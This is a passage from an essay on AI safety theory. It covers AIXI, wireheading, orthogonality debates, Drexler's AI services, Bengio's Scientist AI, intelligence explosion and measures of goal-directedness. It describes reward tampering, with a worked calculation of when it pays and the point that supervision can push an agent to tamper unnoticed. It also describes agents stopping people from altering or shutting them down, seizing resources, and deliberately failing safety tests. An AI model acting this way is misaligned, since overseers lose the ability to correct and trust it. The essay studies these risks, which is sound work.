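The comparison favours not using the box, since it assumes that if there is no box, an agent that tries to use one gets nothing and an agent that doesn't try gets the maximum. Even so, using the box is better when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, although written in formal notation, are not complete proofs.

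*AIXIjs* includes a small demonstration in which an agent moves around a grid and collects ordinary rewards. One tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10^16, which gives an agent that only maximises reward a strong incentive to go there.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that AIXI can't be sure what its designers wanted, because it observes the reward but never separately observes what the reward is meant to indicate. Suppose a robot gets a reward each day for cleaning a room. One explanation is that a clean room produces the reward. Another is that the reward is whatever number arrives through a certain cable. Both explanations fit everything that has happened so far, and the robot can test them only by interfering with the cable.

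Suppose cleaning earns an average of 0.8 a day, the robot has 100 days left, and it gives the cable explanation a probability of 20%. If it keeps cleaning, its expected total is 80. If it interferes with the cable and the cable explanation is right, it gets 100. If that explanation is wrong, it loses a day's reward and goes back to cleaning, for an expected total of 79.2. Interfering therefore has an expected total of about 83.4, and it is better than cleaning whenever the cable explanation has a probability above about 4%.

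This assumes that the robot loses only one day if an attempt fails. If people would switch the robot off for good after a failed attempt, the probability would have to be above 80%. Supervision can therefore discourage tampering, but it also gives the robot a reason to do it unnoticed.

Legg and Hutter's score does not penalise an agent for tampering with its reward. They kept reward outside the agent's direct control, but their set of environments includes some in which the agent can act on the machinery that sends the reward. In those environments, reward obtained by tampering counts like any other, so an agent that refuses to tamper can score lower than one that tampers. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* says that AIXI, the agent with the highest score, cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it would eventually hijack its reward. AIXI would therefore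 be a poor choice for many of the tasks that people might want to give it.

### From tampering to danger

An agent that gives itself the maximum reward is useless to its owners, and it might also be dangerous. Ring and Orseau considered a version in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Once the agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1 in every round, it can lose reward only if something alters the agent itself. They argued that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is then the same as that of an agent whose only purpose is to preserve its code. If people were among the things that could alter it, such an agent would have a reason to stop them.

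That agent differs slightly from AIXI, which cannot represent a change to its own program. The survival result is therefore more relevant to real machines than to AIXI, the agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises a stronger conclusion from Cohen's paper. Under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for things like growing food. As in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips, the agent wants to be as certain as possible, in this case of its future reward, and it can always use more energy to protect that reward. The argument requires an agent that cares about tiny improvements in certainty far into the future. A system that stopped when its prospects were good enough, or considered only the next hour, would have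 no such incentive to keep taking energy.

Wireheading is also not inevitable for every agent. Ring and Orseau found that an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box, because it would hide the part of the world the agent could still learn from. Hibbard proposed calculating an agent's success from its model of the world instead of from the signal it receives. An agent that wants the room to be clean, and understands that breaking the sensor doesn't clean it, gains nothing by breaking the sensor. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied when tampering helps an agent and found changes to the objective that remove the incentive to alter the reward function.

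But removing an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward signal does not make its goal safe. An agent that wants paperclips, and not just a signal indicating that there are many, still has reason to gather resources and prevent people from turning it off. AIXI's behaviour therefore supports the instrumental convergence thesis only in part. It shows how pursuing one particular goal can lead to harm, and some of the details apply only to agents that receive their goal as a signal.

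### Whether a high score implies a lasting goal

Universal intelligence measures how much reward an agent collects. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous also depends on the system continuing to pursue some outcome after people deploy it. An environment that never gives a reward adds nothing to any agent's score, so the score contains no information about how an agent would behave there.

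Even when there are rewards, nearly all of an agent's expected score comes from some finite number of initial rounds. An agent that copied AIXI for those rounds and then did nothing forever would score close to the maximum, and so would one that copied AIXI for equally long and then started pursuing a goal of its own. A high score therefore doesn't show which of these an agent will do later.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with the finished model. AIXI pursues reward for as long as it runs. Developers may use rewards to adjust a language model during training, but when someone later asks it to summarise a document, there is usually no reward signal for it to maximise or take over. Training might have given the model lasting aims, or it might only do the task in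 front of it. Finding out requires evidence about the model beyond how capable it is.

The argument would apply better, however, if developers used Legg and Hutter's measure to select programs. In his thesis, Legg considered breeding intelligent programs by artificial evolution, with universal intelligence as the test of which programs survive. This would select programs that pursue whatever reward they are offered, as persistently as the test requires.

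### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis doesn't fit Legg and Hutter's formula very well, because an agent that ignored every reward to make paperclips would count as unintelligent, however good it was at making them. To score highly, an agent must act as if it wanted reward, either for its own sake or because reward helps with something else. The thesis fits better with Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on the agent's own preferences, or with Bostrom's informal definition.

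Even Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. He says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one about what is likely, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the evidence warrants. A superintelligence could want to count grains of sand, but we can't infer from this how often developers would build one that did.

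Bostrom has a separate reason to worry. He thinks it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare, because the first goal is much simpler to specify. Whether he is right depends on how developers build their systems. His argument fits a program with a hand-written goal better than a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Such a model may acquire a good understanding of what people value without anyone specifying it, although it could understand those values without sharing them.

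The word "most" in the instrumental convergence thesis has no clear meaning until someone decides how to weight the infinitely many possible goals, just as universal intelligence has no definite value until someone chooses a reference machine. Bostrom more carefully refers to a wide range of goals. The argument about danger depends on the goals that training is likely to produce, which may be a very unusual selection.

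The same distinction between ability and inclination applies to cooperation. Genewein and colleagues note that the universal intelligence score covers all computable cooperative tasks, so an agent that maximised it could, in principle, work with others. They add that building a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably take deep thought and careful training. An agent may cooperate only while doing so brings reward.

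### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for superintelligence being dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces that case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together, these premises are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI might end human existence.

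They think the first premise is about general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* says that a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly objects that Bostrom's book uses three senses of intelligence: performing the cognitive tasks that people can perform, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning.

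Müller and Cannon then consider the argument with "intelligence" meaning general intelligence in both premises, and they doubt that this kind of intelligence is compatible with every goal. People can think about their goals, decide that some are bad and change them, so a machine with greater abilities should be able to do so too. For example, someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a mistake.

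Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be beyond human control if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Chess programs are already far better than people at chess, but they are not a threat because they have no information about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to consider the wider world. An adult playing a young child does this, and may decide that enjoying the game together matters more than winning. Müller and Cannon argue that a program with this wider view should also be able to question its goal.

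Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who warn about superintelligence assume the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. But they assume it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the third.

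AIXI is a good answer to part of this. Müller and Cannon cite it as a standard model of instrumental intelligence and agree that it cannot revise its reward. Yet AIXI considers every computable environment, not just a chessboard, including environments where the opponent has a bank account and the computer has a power switch. It could also learn what people regard as wrong, because that would help it predict them. So an agent that takes the widest possible view of the world and never questions its final goal is at least a coherent idea. Nobody can build AIXI, however, so this does not prove that real systems with such a wide view would be equally rigid.

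Häggström (2021) gives a more detailed reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, but asks what standard it would use to judge that goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to protecting ecosystems still has the goal of making paperclips while it decides. It will therefore judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, and will nearly always keep its goal.

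Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the protection of ecosystems as its goal, and offers it 10^17 paperclips if it complies. The paperclip maximiser agrees and rewrites its goal because it expects this to result in more paperclips.

Häggström answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing between being able to consider a thought and concluding that it is true. AlphaGo+++ could consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "utility" means the number of games it wins, the thought is false, and a more intelligent machine should be less likely to believe it. Similarly, greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

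This reply assumes that there are no moral truths independent of the machine's goals. Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that such truths exist, leaves some questions open. In 2012, Bostrom had tried to avoid the problem by arguing that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to understand them. Müller and Cannon would probably say that such a machine lacks general intelligence, but it could still harm people.

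When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that its goal would then not have been paperclip maximisation in the first place. This makes it true by definition that a maximiser keeps its goal, except in special bargains, but it doesn't show that real systems will be maximisers. People often seem not to be, and Häggström says it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. A machine with vague or conflicting aims might revise them by reflecting, as people do, and the new aims might be better or worse.

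### The argument without the word "intelligence"

The best defence against Müller and Cannon is to leave "intelligence" out. The argument can instead refer directly to what a system can do:

1. Developers may build systems that are far better than people at predicting events and at making and carrying out plans, in most of the areas that matter for power.
2. Some of these systems will persistently work towards particular outcomes.
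3. A system can have all of this competence and work towards outcomes that are bad for people.
4. For many outcomes, it helps to have more resources and to prevent shutdown.
5. So unless someone makes sure that the outcomes are acceptable, such a system may do enormous harm, and people may be unable to stop it.

These five statements all refer to the same competence, so the argument no longer depends on a word with two meanings. Bostrom gives much the same reason for his definition. He argues that skill at planning is what matters for predicting what a system will do, whether or not the system also deserves to be called rational or wise. Someone who prefers Chollet's definition, or who thinks no machine can be intelligent, still has to consider whether the five statements are true.

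Müller and Cannon already accept part of this. They write that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly, although they don't attribute this to superintelligence. Their remaining objection amounts to a prediction that a system competent enough to escape human control would also examine its goals and improve them. The theory supports this only weakly, since AIXI combines the greatest possible breadth with a fixed goal, and a competent person can reflect at length on a cruel aim and keep it.

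The second statement in the new version also makes explicit the assumption that a very intelligent system has goals and is pursuing them, which was easy to overlook in the original definition. Being able to achieve goals does not imply a plan to do so. A locksmith can open most of the front doors on a street without wanting to enter any of the houses. No definition of intelligence can establish the assumption, which needs evidence about what developers build and how those systems behave when people leave them to work on their own.

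## Superintelligence under definitions that do not require goals

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous applies only to systems that keep working towards particular outcomes. Several researchers think developers could build a superintelligence that does not do this, such as a large collection of services, a machine that explains and predicts, or an extremely fast learner.

### Drexler's superintelligent services

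Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, begins by distinguishing two senses of "intelligence". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing difficult work well. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is about adult competence, but Drexler thinks it encourages readers to imagine a machine with both qualities. The two usually go together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them. A training algorithm produces a system, which the developers release as fixed software that need not learn anything more.

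Drexler describes superintelligence as "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft. Together, the services would cover every task people want done, including developing new services. AI research could then speed up enormously as AI systems did more of it. But designing chips, testing algorithms and building benchmarks are separate jobs, so no single system would have to rewrite itself.

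Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A superb translator would need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends when the text is finished, and it gains nothing by surviving longer or acquiring more computers. Drexler draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with a goal limited in scope and time. Self-preservation and resource gathering would only waste effort on such a task, so developers who optimise a system for speed and cost will tend to remove them.

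A narrow goal does not by itself limit the resources a machine might use. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The task also needs limits on time and resources. Most commercial work has such limits, because clients want results quickly and cheaply.

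Drexler concludes that self-improving general agents offer "no compelling value", since services could do anything useful that such agents could. This may be true of the economy as a whole, but it is less convincing for one person or company. Someone who wants to get richer may prefer a system that keeps finding its own ways to make money to a thousand services they have to combine themselves. Drexler gives a similar example of a program with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall and then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

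He also concedes that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents, that no clear line separates services from agents, and that someone will probably build general agents unless others prevent it. He expects competition to make people hand over decisions mainly where speed matters, as on a battlefield. For strategic decisions, he says, there is time to evaluate an AI system's advice. But a company that checks every plan may still lose to a competitor that skips the checks.

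Later developments only partly fit Drexler's account. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI rewrote Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks. The job had a client and a clear end, as Drexler would expect. But a system that can plan and act for that long can also take on a job with no clear end if a user assigns it.

### A scientist that only answers questions

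*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. The paper divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the ways a system can act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control. They would remove goal-directedness and limit the affordances to giving answers.

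Under one definition, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers train it with twice as much weight on one category as on another.

The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. An inference machine averages over the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The design is close to the predictive half of AIXI, without the step that picks the most rewarding action. It also has the problem of the reference machine, because Bengio and colleagues leave open which language to state the theories in.

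The Scientist AI could be used to check the actions that other AI systems plan to take. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but an action has a 10% chance of causing a blackout under the first and no chance under the second. The Scientist AI would output a probability of 5%, whereas a system that used only the second theory would output zero. An operator who accepts risks of up to 1% would block the action based on the first estimate and allow it based on the second.

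Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world, because people act on its answers. An election forecast, for example, might change the result. If several forecasts would each come true once people heard them, the system could in effect choose the winner. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or its answer had no effect. They would also train it on fixed data, so that it could not improve its training score by changing the world. A system that maximised its long-term accuracy, by contrast, could have a reason to make the world more predictable.

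The questions themselves can leave room for influence too. The probability of an answer Y given a condition X is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\text{ and }Y)}{P(X)}$$

If X contradicts itself, the fraction's numerator and denominator are both zero, and any answer is consistent with the training. Bengio and colleagues want to detect questions with a contradictory X, so that each remaining question has a single correct answer and the system cannot choose between answers.

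A user can easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and propose that a second copy of the Scientist AI block any question or answer that is too likely to cause harm. This safeguard works only while the owner keeps the second copy running. They add that laws and treaties are also needed, because companies and countries are competing to build more autonomous systems.

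Another worry is that a system that predicts people well has to represent what they want and how they deceive one another. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model an agent without being one. A detective can work out what a thief will do next without wanting to steal. But a language model's predictions can easily become actions. If the text so far comes from someone pursuing a goal, a model that predicts human writing will continue it as that person would. If a program then carries out what the model writes, the prediction has the same effect as a decision.

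The Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate statements, and estimate the probability of each. This is a real difference in the training objective, but a neural network would only approximate the ideal. When the proposal was published, researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models. Bengio and colleagues, who made the proposal, also concede that if someone asks for a plan, the most probable plans might resemble those of a system that maximises reward.

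### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, a superintelligence would be a system that could master almost any new job from a handful of examples. Such a system would not need goals, but fast learning would be very useful to one that had them. Suppose an agent's plan required breaking into a computer network, and it did not know how. If it could learn after three failed attempts instead of three thousand, people would have far fewer chances to notice. A safety test showing that the agent lacked this skill would also be less reassuring.

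Chollet had a different reason for not expecting a runaway superintelligence. His 2017 essay, listed on his website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, argues against the idea that AI systems could keep designing better successors until they far surpassed humans. He wrote that intelligence depends on its situation, including a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild do not learn to speak. Improving only the brain is therefore like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

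Chollet also argued that no individual human could build an AI system more intelligent than themselves, because doing so takes a civilisation, with its books, computers and accumulated science. He thought the same limit would apply to AI systems. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain unusual power over the world.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky asks why the same reasoning would not show that humans can do little more than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the cleverest do not build rockets. He adds that human brains are all very similar, so the limits of the cleverest people are weak evidence about the limits of machines.

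Chollet's essay had also cited the No Free Lunch theorem to show that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replies that generality comes in degrees, and illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is the best possible predictor if that happens to be the bias, but it cannot adapt to any other. Another uses Laplace's rule, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of

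$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. The rule can learn any bias, but if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, it ends up giving heads a probability of about a third on every toss. A person would notice the pattern and predict each toss correctly. None of these predictors is best in every possible world, but the person can predict well in more kinds of world than Laplace's rule, and Laplace's rule in more than the fixed guess. Chollet's later definition is compatible with this, since it measures generality over a chosen range of tasks, and his website now describes his research aim as general intelligence.

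Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This refutes the claim that a machine can never outdo a civilisation without its help, but it is weaker evidence that a machine could do so in science. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the rules of Go fit on about a page of code, so a program can generate as many practice games as its computers allow. Nobody has a complete rulebook for biology or economics, and experiments take time. Chollet's argument about situations is more persuasive in those fields.

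### Chollet's claims and the progress since 2017

Chollet wrote in 2017 that existing AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go. That was a fair description then, but it is not now. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements that include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. AI systems have also proposed a proof, in a form a computer can check, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. These systems did not have human bodies or childhoods. Chollet could answer that they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is a kind of culture, but his essay gave little reason to expect that writing would be enough.

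His claim about the pace of progress is harder to judge. He wrote that science had advanced at a steady, linear rate even though people put exponentially more resources into it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent decades, but blamed human bureaucracies. In AI, Genewein and colleagues estimate three kinds of yearly growth:

| What grows | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 |
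| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 |

Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Spending is a resource, so Chollet would expect it to grow this way. Algorithmic efficiency is a result of research, and it has not grown linearly. If the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, it is about 59,000 times smaller after ten years.

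This does not show whether the ability to solve problems has grown linearly, because that ability has no natural unit. Genewein and colleagues cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that scores on many benchmarks had risen at an accelerating rate. But going from 80% to 90% on a test may be much harder than going from 10% to 20%, or much easier.

Chollet also wrote that superhuman AI would take centuries of collective work and would still be unable to design something better than itself. That timescale now looks much too long, as Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI may be possible within a decade. AI systems already help to improve AI, for instance by designing better chip circuits, but this is consistent with Chollet's view. He expected AI systems to contribute to progress but denied that their contributions would cause an intelligence explosion.

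That part remains in dispute. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the takeoff towards fully automated AI research is happening, and reports that others expect many obstacles to slow it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models how better software could lead to still better software, even with a fixed amount of computing power. The main obstacles are that limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new system may take months. Forethought thinks developers could plausibly get around both. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth usually levels off eventually, but nobody knows when it would here.

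Even if Chollet is right that an intelligence explosion is implausible, a system that took thirty years to become far more capable than people could do as much harm as one that took a month, although people would have more time to prepare.

### Measuring goal-directedness separately from capability

If capability and the pursuit of goals are different properties, researchers should be able to measure them separately. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes measuring the pursuit of goals by how much better one can predict a system's choices when one assumes that it is pursuing a particular goal, at whatever level of competence best fits its behaviour.

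Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two paths, one of which leads to cheese. If it always takes that path, assuming that it wants cheese predicts every choice perfectly and saves one bit per choice compared with a blind guess. If it takes the path 80% of the time, the saving is about 0.28 bits, and if it chooses at random, there is none. The saving is the same whether the 80% mouse is only mildly interested in cheese or wants it badly and often makes mistakes.

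Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to solve this problem by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

$$GD=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

Each result is an average over many attempts. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm, the model could reach 17 cm if it fully used its abilities, and it reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

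Everitt and colleagues assessed what each model could do by testing the steps of a task separately. The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In one task it had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In others it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions to its actions or irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. They ran eight models 30 times on each task with each number of blocks, and simulated how well each model would have done if it had performed every step as well as it did in isolation.

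Most of the models performed worse than their abilities allowed. They all took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

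The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four main tasks, but this order had little to do with how well they performed, so capability did not determine goal-directedness in these models. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it close to its full ability.

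The result has limited scope. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. They also measured only how hard a model pursued the goal in its instructions, so a system that made little effort for its user while working hard towards its own aim would get a low score. A model that takes too few measurements may also be following a habit from training, such as keeping its answers short.

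Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in 300 simulated grids, ten times each. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side, and some were open and others were mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

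Three further experiments used a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could handle a step that was useful only as a means to the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key there (71%) than without it (76%).

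The mazes together suggest that the model fetched the key partly because of its plan and partly because it tended to fetch keys in general, perhaps because keys are usually useful in the texts it learned from. The maze with the door would not have shown the second cause on its own. This matters for the argument about instrumental goals because a system could acquire a tendency to gather resources in the same way, without working out that they would help. Such a tendency might be easier to train away, but it could also appear in tasks where the resources had no use.

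Arghal and colleagues could also read a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. After the model had reasoned in words, its internal activity contained less about the layout and more about the next move. These findings are better evidence of goal pursuit than behaviour alone, but a system can represent a goal without pursuing it. For example, a Scientist AI that predicted the model's moves would need a similar map.

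### What a definition can settle

The definition of intelligence determines what a test measures and what developers try to improve, so it can indirectly affect safety. Developers who select systems for the reward they collect will favour different systems from developers who select for accurate forecasts or for learning from few examples. Everitt and colleagues warn that training models to score highly on their measure could make the models more persistent. The measure could also help developers notice when a model has become more persistent than they intended.

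A definition cannot determine how a trained system will behave. A model will behave the same whether its company calls it an agent or a service. Drexler's services might be safe because they have limited time and resources, and the Scientist AI might be safe because its training does not depend on what happens in the world. Both are engineering claims, and either could be false. Bengio and colleagues do not expect their system to develop goals by accident, but they say this needs more research.

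Behavioural tests can answer only part of that question. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if doing so served those goals. This is true whatever its developers had in mind when they tried to make it intelligent.
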